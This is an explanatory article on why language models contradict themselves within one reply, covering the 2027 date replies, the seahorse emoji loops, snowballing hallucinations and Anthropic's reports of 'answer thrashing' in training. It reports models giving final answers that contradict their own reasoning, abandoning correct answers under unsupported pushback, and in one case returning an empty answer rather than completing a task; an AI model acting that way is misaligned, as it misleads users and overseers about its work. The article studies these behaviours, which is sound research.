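# Why language models reverse their own stated position partway through a single reply

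## What counts as a reversal and how a reply is written

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Sometimes a model states an answer, an opinion or a refusal and then contradicts or withdraws it later in the same reply, even though nobody has interrupted or supplied new information.

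Landymore (2026), in *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, recorded a simple case in January 2026. Asked whether 2027 is next year, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened with "No, 2027 is not next year." It then gave the date as January 15, 2026, concluded that next year would be 2027, wrote "wait, let me reconsider that", and finished with a yes.

A reversal is a change, within one reply, from a stated position to another that cannot be true, or cannot be held, alongside the first. Claude's reply about whether 2027 is next year qualifies because its two answers cannot both be true. The reply moved from a wrong answer to a right one, but a move from right to wrong would also count.

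### Four forms

Claude's reply is a retraction, a reversal that the model marks openly. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, use the word for a spontaneous, immediate acknowledgement that an answer is wrong, whether or not a correct one follows. They found retractions rare in ordinary chat models. Three fairly small models retracted between 1.5 and 26 percent of their wrong answers, depending on the model and question set. Missing knowledge does not explain the low rates, because Yang and Jia kept only wrong answers that the same model contradicted when asked about the facts separately. They left out models that reason at length before answering, which retract frequently.

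In an unmarked contradiction, a reply states two conflicting positions and withdraws neither. Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026), in *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI*, asked a small version of the Llama 3 model which river flows through the German city of Braunschweig. The model named the Oder (the correct answer is the Oker) and went on, in the same sentence, "however, the Oder River does not flow through Braunschweig". "However" signals a contrast, but the sentence never withdraws its first half, so a reader cannot tell from the text which half to trust. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with search results, contradicted itself in a similar way on the 2027 question, giving next year as 2028 and the year after that as 2027.

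Which label fits a reply can depend on where the reply stops. Claude had already written both that 2027 is not next year and that next year would be 2027 before it wrote "wait". If the reply had ended just before that word, it would have been an unmarked contradiction.

A final answer can also conflict with the reasoning trace, the working text that some models write before they answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. On a multiple-choice question about where tonsillar tissue lies in the throat, the model ended its trace with "The answer is C" but then answered D, a conflict that someone reading only the final answer would miss.

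The last form of reversal is a refusal that turns into compliance, or the opposite. A refusal is a position on what the reply will do, so declining to help and then helping contradicts it. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates refusal training with two possible replies to a person who asks how to embezzle money. One calls embezzlement a felony and declines, and the other recommends starting with fake expense reports. A single reply that declined and then recommended fake expense reports would be a reversal.

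### Hard cases

Good writing often changes direction without reversing a position. A workable test is to ask whether one person could consistently assert both the earlier and later statements about the same thing under the same conditions.

Qualified claims are usually consistent. "Most birds fly, but penguins do not" is consistent, while "All birds fly, but penguins do not" is a small reversal because the exception refutes the rule. Shifts of emphasis are harder to classify. *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of synthetic test conversations, treats a change from "primary factor" to "one of several factors" as a self-contradiction when it happens between turns. That is too strict by the side-by-side test, since the main cause of something is normally one of several causes. The change becomes a reversal if the later sentence denies that the factor was the main one.

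A reply about whether a town should close its centre to cars reverses its position only if it recommends the closure outright and later recommends against it, without saying that the two recommendations apply in different circumstances. Setting out the traders' case and then the residents' case is not a reversal, however sharply the two sides disagree, because this takes no position.

Reversals are harder to identify when a reply adds a condition that changes its conclusion. Suppose a reply says that the user can deduct a cost from tax, then adds that employees cannot. If the user never mentioned a job, the addition only narrows the first answer. But if the user said at the start that they are an employee, the first answer was about an employee, and the reply has reversed. Identifying a reversal therefore requires checking the prompt as well as the reply. The benchmark in *Beyond Correctness*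 (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise does not count hedges or stated differences of condition as contradictions.

Writers also correct themselves for effect, as in "a good year, no, a great one". Classical rhetoric calls this epanorthosis, and *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) treats its overuse by language models as a stylistic tic. The example is not a reversal, because a great year is also a good year, but a search for retractions would still pick up the "no".

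### Writing one token at a time

Nearly all current chatbots write by autoregressive generation, which means they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on all the text before it. Anthropic describes the model underlying Claude this way.

Jurafsky and Martin use the phrase "So long and thanks for" to show the procedure. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In their example, "all" gets 44 percent, "the" gets 33 percent, and "your" and "that" get less. The software then samples, drawing one token at random according to those probabilities. If it draws "all", it adds "all" to the text and runs the model again on the longer version, where "the" now has a probability of 77 percent. The loop repeats until the software draws a special token that ends the reply.

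Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. The model almost always picks the most likely token when the temperature is low, and picks unlikely ones more often as it rises.

At each step, the model reads the prefix, which is the prompt plus whatever part of the reply already exists. The model's earlier words therefore influence its later ones, which is called self-conditioning. Words that somebody else put in the reply also have this effect. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* shows developers how to prefill a reply by placing chosen text at its start. If the reply already begins with "The answer is (", the model needs to add little more than a letter. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards no longer accept prefilling, but researchers still use it on other models because it lets them choose the "earlier position".

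A token normally stays once the model has written it. A person typing an email can delete a hasty "No" before anyone sees it, but the model's basic loop has no deletion step, so the only way to deal with a bad opening is to write something after it. Fingscheidt and colleagues compare this to dictating a letter, where the speaker hears what they have just said and can add to it but cannot remove it from the page. They offer the comparison as a hypothesis based only on the sentence about the Oder, but the underlying mechanism is not in doubt. In the 2027 reply, the software had to select "No" before Claude had written out the date that determines the right answer.

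Software around the model can make exceptions. *HRBench* (2026), a benchmark of ways to switch models between quick answers and longer reasoning, includes a set-up that searches a quick reply for 55 words and phrases such as "wait" and "scratch that". If one appears, the software discards the reply and has the model write another in its full reasoning mode, so the user would never see the retraction.

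### The reasoning trace and the visible answer

A reasoning trace lets a model work through a question before it answers. In Anthropic's interface, blocks of "thinking" come before blocks of ordinary text, and a developer can choose to display the thinking as a summary. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe thinking as always on in Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, with the model deciding how much to think. With models like this, the hesitation over 2027 may take place in the trace, so that the visible answer is a plain yes even though the model reversed its position before giving it.

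The same process generates the trace and the answer, and a trace that stays in the prefix can strongly influence the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) compares two ways of connecting them. In one, the model continues from a stored trace into its answer. In the other, a separate request gives the model the trace as input, alongside the evidence. When the current evidence contradicted the trace's conclusion, the model repeated the outdated conclusion if it was continuing from the trace, but followed the evidence if it received the trace in a separate request. The answer therefore depended on how the model was given the trace as well as on the trace's wording.

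Li and colleagues found that a model can give a wrong answer even when its reasoning trace reached the right one. They asked Qwen3-32B a question, pushed back eight times without offering evidence, and looked at the first reply in which a correct answer turned wrong. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the trace in that reply still reached the correct option in 50.7 percent of cases, though there were few cases and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 39 to 62 percent. With the separate trace switched off, the share dropped to 12.8 percent, but the model abandoned its correct answer on 30.1 percent of questions, compared with 12.0 percent with the trace on. The trace seems to have made these failures less common overall while making the mismatch more common among those that remained.

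### What post-training adds

To make an assistant, developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in enormous quantities of text, then put it through further stages known collectively as post-training. Jurafsky and Martin describe instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests paired with suitable responses, and preference alignment, in which it learns to produce the kind of reply that raters preferred over an alternative.

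Post-training gives a model a persona, the character, with its manner and values, that the model presents in a reply. Developers reinforce the persona with a system prompt, a text that sets the model's role and tone and that the software places before the user's message without showing the user. Refusals also come from post-training. In the embezzlement example, training makes the opening of a refusal more probable and the opening about expense reports less probable. The loop that generates the reply has no separate rule that keeps the rest of the reply consistent with its first sentence. After "I can't help with that", the model still predicts the rest one token at a time.

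Specialised training may strengthen a habit of self-correction that language models already have. Developers train reasoning models to work through problems at length, and phrases such as "Wait" are common in their traces. But *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that every model tested could recover from errors planted in its reasoning, including models whose makers had not advertised any training for it. A phrase such as "Wait" is also weak evidence that the model has checked its work. *Artificial Epanorthosis* argues that self-correction is a genuine ability only when it is grounded in something concrete, such as a software tool's result or a fact the model has looked up, and that otherwise the model may only be appearing to reconsider.

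### Changing an answer after the user objects

A reversal happens within a single reply, where the only new text is the model's own. A chatbot that backs down when a user challenges it has changed its answer between replies, which doesn't count as a reversal. The user's objection becomes part of the prefix, so the model is responding to something new, and it should change its answer if the user is right. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) similarly distinguishes a model that fixes an error while still writing from one that reviews its work when prompted by a follow-up message.

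Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, measured how an objection that contains no argument affects a model's answer. They gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, each with a single correct answer. They followed the first answer with one of three prompts: "Are you sure?", "You are wrong!", or a request to rate confidence from 1 to 100. Each follow-up started afresh from the same first answer, so no challenge could influence another. They checked the answers by hand without seeing which model had written them.

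| Model | Correct at first (of 200) | Correct after "Are you sure?" | Correct after "You are wrong!" | Correct answers lost after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 | 30 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 | 14 |

After being told "You are wrong!", Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 131 correct answers to 49, while Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 169 to 166. Claude abandoned 93 correct answers and corrected 11 wrong ones. GPT-5.2, by contrast, lost far more correct answers after the mild question than after the flat contradiction, so a model's firmness under one kind of challenge does not reliably predict its firmness under another.

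The study has no condition in which the user simply repeats the question, and some answers would presumably have changed on a second attempt anyway. For Claude that effect looks small. After "Are you sure?" it lost 9 correct answers and gained 10, whereas its accuracy collapsed after "You are wrong!".

One question about a date cannot establish a link between this weakness and the 2027 replies. There is some reason to suspect one, because the models overlap. Landymore found that ChatGPT 5.2 also went from no to yes within one reply, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had, while Gemini 3 answered correctly straight away. Saadat and Nemzer had seen the same models, or near relatives, give way or hold firm. But nobody had challenged Claude when it wrote "you're right to question this" on its way to yes.

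## Recorded cases in public chatbots and in training

Most public examples of reversals are screenshots of chatbots failing at very easy questions. Developers also see reversals while training models, and Anthropic has described some in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

### Questions about the date

The replies about whether 2027 is next year date from mid-January 2026. Landymore reports that the free version of ChatGPT, running model 5.2, opened with "No", a smiling emoji and an emphatic statement that 2027 is not next year. It then wrote "Wait — sorry, let me restate that clearly", gave the current year as 2026 and concluded that the correct answer was yes. Although ChatGPT described this as restating its answer, it openly replaced no with yes, so the reply is a retraction, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's was.

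Google's AI Overview did not retract its opening "No". It correctly gave the current year as 2026 but said 2027 was "two years away" and put 2028 in between. A short list in the same answer repeated this order. The summary misordered the years in a way that fit its "No", whereas the two chatbots retracted theirs and kept the years in the correct order.

Another AI Overview on the same subject gave a different reason for its "No", stating that "the current year is 2025 (as of early 2026)". "No" would be correct if the year were 2025. An outdated sense of the year may also have caused the chatbots' mistake, because a model learns from text written before its release, and 2027 was not next year when people wrote most of that text. The other possible cause is early commitment, in which the reply gives its verdict before working through the question.

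Google's AI Overviews had made a similar mistake eight months before. In Search Engine Land's *Is it Tuesday?* (2025), Danny Goodwin collected wrong answers they gave on and around May 29, 2025. The search consultant Lily Ray had shared one of these on LinkedIn. The article's summary line renders it as "No, it isn't 2025, this year is 2025!" As in the 2027 case, the reply denied something true about the year, then gave the right year, and withdrew neither statement.

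The other answers in Goodwin's collection were wrong and disagreed with one another, but none changed position partway through. One gave the date correctly as May 29 but called it a Wednesday, when it was a Thursday. Another put the year at 2024.

An AI Overview also has a possible source of error that a plain chatbot reply may lack. It cites web pages, and if their text is in the prefix, an outdated page could make the answer wrong. The citations do not show whether this happened. When Goodwin followed the link cited for "Wednesday", it led to Google's own homepage, which gave no day of the week.

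### The seahorse emoji

The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard set of emoji, has never added a seahorse, although many people are sure they remember one. According to SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025), a hobby project, people began testing chatbots on whether the emoji exists after a user posted ChatGPT's answer on X on September 6, 2025.

Replies about a seahorse emoji were much longer and stranger than the ones about 2027. In *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire*, Tangermann quotes one that began with "Yes" and a tropical fish emoji, listed several other sea animals, and then offered "specifically" a horse's face. It then gave a unicorn as the official seahorse emoji, wrote "oops, no wait, that's unicorn", and gave a dragon as the real one. In another reply, GPT-5 gave a "FINAL ACTUAL TRUE ANSWER", which was the unicorn again, followed by two question marks and the words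 "stop brain". One user received a reply containing hundreds of emoji.

Claude Sonnet 4 did something similar when Tangermann's publication tried it. It offered a unicorn emoji and corrected itself, then did the same with a wave. It apologised, wrote that it does not display emoji reliably, and ended by stating that there is "definitely a seahorse emoji in the standard Unicode emoji set".

In that reply, Claude retracted each claim about which symbol was the seahorse but kept the claim that a seahorse emoji exists. It blamed the failures on unreliable display, which made them seem consistent with that claim. But the display had worked, since Claude had correctly identified the unicorn and the wave that it had just written. A model can therefore correct itself several times in one reply and still answer the user's question incorrectly.

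In *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, a test by the German technology news site heise, GPT-5 changed direction repeatedly but eventually reached the right answer and suggested combining existing symbols instead. Google's Gemini and Meta AI gave the right answer directly, as did Google's AI Mode when Tangermann's publication tried it.

### Why the wrong symbols keep coming

Theia Vogel, who describes herself as an independent AI researcher, investigated the emoji replies in a post summarised on her website, vgel.me, as explaining why models "go into doom loops over a nonexistent emoji". She used the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's internal state partway through its calculation into the token the model would produce if it stopped there.

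The mechanism depends on how a model turns its internal state into a word. *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, a blog post that links to Vogel's thread on X and credits the explanation to Brian Huang, illustrates it with the word "hello". Before each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, its internal state. The final layer holds a list of the same length for every token in the vocabulary. It multiplies the state by each stored list, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get that token's score. A higher score means a higher probability, so to write "hello", the model has to reach a state that closely resembles the stored list for "hello".

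For a seahorse emoji, the state comes out as something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". Call those two parts *s* and *e*, and call a token's stored list *w*. The token's score is then roughly *w·s* + *w·e*, where the dot stands for the multiplying and adding just described. A token for a seahorse emoji would score highly on both parts, but there isn't one. The software still has to pick something, so the best partial match wins. (Some emoji take several tokens to write, which complicates the arithmetic but leaves the argument intact.)

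The symbols the chatbots produced fit this account well. They were mostly sea animals, along with a horse, a unicorn and a dragon. If the models had been failing at emoji in general, flags and vehicles should have turned up too.

Once the software has picked a unicorn, the model continues from a text with a unicorn where a seahorse should be, and the likely next words are a correction. The correction "no wait, that's unicorn" retracts only the unicorn. The claim that a seahorse emoji exists is still in the text, so the model builds the same internal state and again can't write the emoji. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) treats the case as an example of a vocabulary gap, where a model can represent something that it can't write with its vocabulary.

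The gap does not explain why the replies open with "Yes". duncan.dev's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* quotes two possible reasons from Vogel. The training text may contain many people who wrongly remember the emoji. Or the models may be generalising, since Unicode includes so many other sea creatures that a seahorse is a reasonable guess. Both reasons could be true. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

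Tangermann instead argues that ChatGPT is so eager to please that it keeps trying to affirm whatever the user asks about. This may help explain the "Yes", although a neutral question about whether an emoji exists gives a model little to agree with. It does not explain why ChatGPT then produces a unicorn emoji.

If Vogel's account is right, a model that wrongly believes the seahorse emoji exists should not retract that claim unless it tries to write the symbol. A few replies published by the software company Opper in *Is there a seahorse emoji* provide a rough check. GPT-4o said that the emoji exists and described it as a small stylised seahorse, but displayed no symbol and corrected nothing. Claude Opus 4.5 also said yes, but it displayed a squid. It then wrote "Wait, let me reconsider", recognised the squid and concluded that there was probably no seahorse emoji. In a second poll under the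 same title, GPT-5 gave a confident yes, again with no symbol and no correction. All three replies are consistent with Vogel's account, though three is a very small sample.

The first of these polls also shows that a count of answers can hide a reversal. Opper recorded Claude Opus 4.5's vote as "Yes" and the result as a unanimous six out of six, although Claude's explanation ended by supporting the opposite answer.

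### How far screenshots can be trusted

A genuine screenshot is enough to show that a reversal happened. The evidence is stronger for the 2027 and seahorse questions because different people got similar replies. Tangermann's publication and heise each tested the seahorse question, and Reddit users had been posting the AI Overview's answer about 2027 for more than a week when Landymore wrote about it.

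Publicly shared replies don't show how often models reverse themselves. People share replies that amuse or alarm them, and few would bother to post a chatbot correctly stating that 2027 is next year, so nobody knows how many ordinary replies there were for each strange one. Measuring a rate would require asking the same model the same question many times, because its replies can differ. Opper's polls took only one reply from each model, so they cannot measure a rate either.

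Screenshots are also poor evidence of why a model reversed itself. They rarely include the temperature or the system prompt, and they may leave out a reasoning trace. ChatGPT's reply about 2027 might reflect a strong tendency to begin with "No", or just an unlucky sample on a question the model usually gets right. Developers can more easily tell these apart because they have the full transcripts from training and can examine the model's internal state.

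### Answer thrashing in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a pattern the company calls answer thrashing, in which the model switches repeatedly between an answer it has worked out and a different one it keeps writing. Anthropic had also seen this pattern in the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

The main example is a geometry problem in which the model has to find the area of a triangle. The model derives the equation −½S = −12, and multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24. The model writes 48 instead, with a tick beside it. It then redoes the multiplication and gets 24, but still gives 48 as its final answer.

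The model spends much of the rest of the trace trying and failing to correct this. It writes "I keep writing 48 by accident" and soon afterwards gives the answer as 48. It apologises, gives 48, writes "NO" and changes to 24, then writes "I JUST TYPED 48 AGAIN". It suggests that a demon has possessed it and proposes to accept 48 and move on. One line reads "I'll go with 48. Just kidding. 24. The answer is 48." In the final write-up, the model correctly derives S = 24, then gives the area as 48 square centimetres on the next line.

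The trace is full of retractions, but the write-up includes none of them. It presents sound working followed by a number that contradicts it, and doesn't acknowledge the contradiction. Li and colleagues found similar mismatches between reasoning and answer after a user had objected several times, but in this case no user was applying pressure.

Chance is a poor explanation for this transcript. Random sampling could produce 48 once, or perhaps twice, but it would be very unlikely to produce the same wrong number after every correction.

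### A wrong label in the training data

Anthropic found that thrashing often occurred on problems for which its answer key was wrong. In the triangle problem, for example, the correct answer is 24, but training rewarded the model more for answering 48.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a grader compares the result with a stored answer called the label, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the triangle problem has the wrong label, 48, an attempt that ends in 48 scores well however poor the working, and an attempt that correctly ends in 24 scores badly. Over time the model learns to associate the problem with 48. It also trains on many problems with correct labels, where careful working leads to high scores. When it is given the triangle problem again, its working leads to 24, but the association it has learned favours 48.

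The reply in the transcript would therefore have earned the higher reward despite contradicting itself, because its boxed answer matched the label. The obvious remedy is to correct the label.

Anthropic used two methods to look for this association inside the model. The first was an attribution graph, which traces an output back through the internal features that contributed to it. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers can connect with a recognisable idea. The graph for the answer "48" led back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem statement. The second was an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal state in words. When applied to a token in the problem statement, it produced descriptions such as "Classic geometry problem recognition… the standard answer is 48."

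The push towards 48 was present before the model began its reply, so the wrong answer cannot have come from the model's own earlier text. Self-conditioning may still have added to the error, since each 48 could have made the next one more likely. Anthropic's account does not separate the two effects.

Both methods read a model's state, and both were applied to a single transcript. A stronger test would be to suppress the "say 48" feature and see whether the model settled on 24, but Anthropic describes no such test for this case. The explanation doesn't rest on the tracing alone, though, because Anthropic also knew that the label was wrong in the direction of 48.

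The seahorse replies look similar, with a wrong symbol, a correction and then another wrong symbol, but no correction could have produced a seahorse emoji because no token for one exists. By contrast, the model could write "24" and did so several times.

Anthropic did not see distressed reasoning of this kind in ordinary pilot deployments and does not expect it to be common outside training. A memorised answer should matter mainly when a question closely matches a training problem, and few users will ask about that exact triangle.

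### Emotion-related features

Because the trace reads as distressed, Anthropic also looked for features related to emotion. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity down into many separate features that researchers label by the kinds of text that activate them.

A feature for panic and anxiety was active in cases of thrashing, but also in many other long reasoning traces that showed no outward distress. Anthropic estimates that it was meaningfully active in about 0.5 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. Many of the thrashing transcripts also activated a feature for apologetic admissions of error, usually about misspeaking or mistyping. A frustration feature was active in some of them, and also when the model got stuck on a difficult integral and wrote "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!" without going back and forth between two answers.

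None of these features is specific to reversals, so they would be poor detectors of thrashing by themselves. They also don't show whether the model feels anything. Anthropic discusses the findings in a chapter on model welfare and says it is uncertain whether that concept applies to Claude.

Anthropic also interviewed Claude Opus 4.6 about the behaviour. One instance described it as the model's own computation "being overridden by something external to its reasoning". This closely matches Anthropic's explanation but is weak support for it, because the company had given drafts of the system card to some of the instances it interviewed.

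### Beyond wrong labels

Two months later Anthropic revised its explanation. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model initially offered only to selected partners, reports cases of thrashing that a wrong label could not fully explain. Some involved variable names in code. Anthropic concluded that memorised sequences in general can cause the behaviour, and that memorised answers are one example.

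*Answer Thrashing*, a set of notes on the system card, describes the two examples that Anthropic published as images. In one, the model kept writing "81.0 mW" when its reasoning pointed to either 405 or 810 milliwatts. In the other, it was supposed to write "UseDefaultIfEmpty" in code but repeatedly wrote "UseFieldNameByDefault", adding "I literally cannot help myself".

The second example is easier to understand in terms of next-token prediction. Both names begin with "Use" and contain "Default". If a model has often seen one continuation of "Use" in a certain kind of code, it may produce that continuation even when the surrounding text calls for the other. The model can then detect the mistake from the finished name, but its next attempt has to start with the same letters, so it may make the same mistake again. Anthropic does not go into this much detail, and the resemblance between the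 names may be a coincidence.

Anthropic also revised its description of the behaviour. For Claude Opus 4.6, it described a model oscillating between two candidate answers, and for Mythos Preview, one that "intends to say a certain word, but outputs a different one". A transcript cannot establish what a model intends, but the new description fits the variable names better, since nothing in that example suggests that the model was undecided about which name was correct.

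Mythos Preview usually recovered and either completed its task or gave the correct response in the text meant for the user. Occasionally it stopped trying to overcome the wrong answer and returned an empty one, such as an empty list, which avoided the contradiction but did not complete the task.

Anthropic repeated the search for emotional patterns on this model, averaging its internal activity over 40 examples of thrashing. Representations of negative emotions, especially "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged", rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while the thrashing continued, and returned to normal when the model recovered. Representations of positive emotions, such as "safe", "content" and "calm", showed the opposite pattern.

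The order of events suggests that the error caused the emotional pattern, rather than the reverse. In the triangle case, by contrast, the "say 48" feature was active well before the first wrong answer. However, an average over 40 examples is an imprecise way to judge which of two closely spaced events came first, and the negative state might still help sustain the loop once it has begun.

Similar states appeared when the model was failing in other ways. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to prove an algebraic inequality that cannot be proved. A representation of desperation rose steadily as the attempts failed, and it stayed high while the model wrote that it was giving up but kept trying. This was a small reversal of what the model had said it would do, and it involved no memorised answer.

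### How often it happens in training

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01 percent of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, or one in 10,000. That is around 70 percent less often than in the training of Claude Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly one in 3,000 for the older model. Both rates are rough because Anthropic gives the first only as an order of magnitude.

Later system cards use a broader measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, counts training transcripts with "sustained uncertainty", in which the model commits to an answer and then changes it at least ten times. An automated grader judged transcripts sampled at regular intervals.

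| Model | What Anthropic counted | Share of training transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Answer thrashing | About 0.03% (implied) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Answer thrashing | About 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Ten or more changes of answer | Above 10% early in post-training |
| Claude Opus 5 | Ten or more changes of answer | Never above 4% |

Thrashing covers only cases where the model keeps producing something it recognises as wrong, while the broader measure includes any repeated change of answer, whatever the cause. The jump from hundredths of a percent to whole percentages therefore does not mean that reversals became hundreds of times more common.

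In one transcript, Claude Opus 5 found two defensible answers to a probability problem, 1/3 and 2/5. It noted that 2/5 made more use of the information in the question and that 1/3 made the problem better defined. It declared 1/3 its final answer, then reconsidered from scratch and rated the two about equally likely to be right. It reversed its position 30 times before committing to one of them.

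The outbursts in the probability transcript are much like those in the triangle transcript ("ARGH ARGH ARGH"), and the grader gave it the highest possible score for distress. But here the model had fairly good reasons for both answers, whereas in the triangle transcript it had no argument for 48 and described writing it as an accident. Fixing a wrong label would not help with the probability problem, because the question itself is ambiguous. The most useful reply would probably give both answers and explain which reading of the question leads to each.

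Some models do this more than others. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports less sustained uncertainty and fewer frustrated outbursts than in Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Mythos 5, especially in the middle stages of training. Anthropic says this suggests its efforts to reduce such behaviour were "at least partly successful". A month later, Opus 5 showed about as much sustained uncertainty as Mythos 5 and more frustrated outbursts than Opus 4.8.

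These rates describe training, where models face many difficult problems and the versions sampled early on are unfinished, so they don't estimate what users see. For Opus 5, Anthropic also analysed around 40,000 conversations from each of its chat and coding products, but it graded the emotional tone of the model's replies and did not count changes of answer. The threshold of ten changes would have excluded the replies about 2027 anyway, because ChatGPT and Claude each changed their answer only once.

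## Theories of why a model contradicts what it has just written

The early-commitment theory attributes reversals to chatbots' habit of answering yes-or-no questions with the verdict first and the explanation after it. People often do the same, but they can work out the answer before speaking. A model without a reasoning trace has to produce its first token before it has written any working, and that working may then support the opposite verdict. The theory fits the replies about 2027.

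The model does some work before it writes its first token, but its fixed number of layers (stages of calculation) limits how much it can work out for any single token. Writing the steps down lets it work out more, because each new token becomes input for the next round of calculation.

### The snowballing experiment

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied what ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 wrote after opening with a wrong answer. They expected errors under two conditions. The first is initial committal, where the prompt leads the model to answer before it explains. The second is that the question is inherently sequential, meaning the model cannot reliably work out the answer in the computation for one token.

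The sequential condition has some mathematical support. A transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use, can solve only highly parallel problems in a single step. If widely held conjectures in complexity theory are true, these do not include finding a route through a network or testing whether a number is prime, once the network or number is above a certain size.

Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 questions of each of three kinds:

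- Is this number prime? They used only primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer was always yes.
- Did a US senator from a given state ever attend a given college? The answer was always no.
- Given twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities, can a traveller get from one named city to another? The answer was again always no.

A wrong answer to any of these questions needs a specific false claim to support it, such as an incorrect factorisation or a flight that doesn't exist, so the researchers could check the explanations as well as the answers. They had the model pick the most likely token every time.

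GPT-4 began 95.67 percent of its replies with yes or no, and ChatGPT began 98.40 percent that way. These answers were often wrong, and both models justified every wrong one. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, which actually multiply to 9685.

Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about the false claims in a new session, with questions such as "Is 9791 divisible by 13?"

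| Questions (500 each) | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: errors recognised | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: errors recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 410 | 396 | 442 | 417 |
| Primes | 339 | 125 | 374 | 346 |
| Senators | 153 | 98 | 435 | 323 |

Averaged over the three sets, GPT-4 identified 87 percent of its own errors and ChatGPT 67 percent, though ChatGPT's average calculated from the counts is closer to 66. Zhang and colleagues use the term "snowballed hallucinations" for these errors, which are false claims that a model makes to fit an earlier mistake but rejects when they are presented alone.

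GPT-4 was wrong on 83 percent of the questions, far more than random guessing would produce. Its opening answers probably reflect a bias toward answers that happened to be wrong in these question sets. Only about one in nine numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, so "no" is a reasonable guess when a model is asked whether an untested number is prime, but here it was always wrong because every number on the list was prime. A similar bias may have raised the recognition rates, because the correct response to a check on a factor or a flight was always "no". ChatGPT, at least, had no strong bias toward "no" when checking its answers about primes, since it recognised only 37 percent of its errors there.

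The most persuasive evidence for early commitment comes from a change to the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step", GPT-4's error rate fell to 3.9 percent and ChatGPT's to 9.4 percent, and both models got every senator question right. Raising the temperature to 0.9 helped far less, with GPT-4 still wrong 81.7 percent of the time.

Working step by step did not eliminate snowballing. GPT-4 recognised 55 of its 58 remaining errors when asked about them separately. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, then invented a third to match. A mistake in the middle of a reply can therefore lead to further errors, just as one at the start can.

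Zhang and colleagues suggest that exposure bias is the cause. During training, a model learns to continue text that people wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own mistakes. A false statement in human writing usually has supporting text nearby, so the model tends to predict support.

### Answer first or reasoning first

*Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) begins with a mistake many chatbots were making at the time, claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Xie gave four models two versions of multiple-choice questions, one asking for the answer first and the other for the reasoning first.

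The two versions led to the same option least often for Gemini 1.5 Flash on logic puzzles, at 65.8 percent, and most often for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a test of humour, at 90.2 percent. The disagreements suggest how often a model's immediate answer differs from the one it would reach by reasoning. Such a difference could lead to a reversal within a single reply, although the disagreements measured here were between separate replies. Some of them are probably due to chance.

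Reasoning before answering raised the score of Llama 3.1 70B from 76.4 to 82.1 percent on a broad set of exam questions, but lowered it from 69.0 to 65.6 percent on questions about common misconceptions.

Claude's replies to two questions show that both answering first and reasoning first can fail. Asked to answer first whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize, Claude said no, then wrote that the Nigerian author Wole Soyinka won the literature prize in 1986. It defended its "no" by arguing that the prize went to him and not to the country. When it reasoned first, it answered correctly. Asked when to watch out for vampires, Claude correctly said that vampires aren't real when it answered first. When it reasoned first, it also began by calling them fictional, but then worked through the folklore and chose "at night". Early commitment would not explain this kind of reversal, because reasoning first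 led to a worse answer than answering immediately.

### Why a model would ever stop defending its opening

Snowballing makes reversals harder to explain. If a wrong opening makes supporting claims more likely, most such replies should stay wrong to the end. That was the usual result in 2023, when Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 admit an initial mistake and revise its answer in only a limited number of cases. Early commitment explains why a model opens with the wrong answer, but a reversal also needs something later in the reply to outweigh the effect of self-conditioning, which researchers have since measured more directly.

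One possibility is that a model reverses itself when it writes something that leaves little room to defend its first answer. GPT-4 could defend its "no" with a false factorisation without any visible conflict, because a false factorisation looks as good as a true one until somebody multiplies it out. But once Claude had written the date, it could keep its "No" only by putting the years in the wrong order, as Google's AI Overview did.

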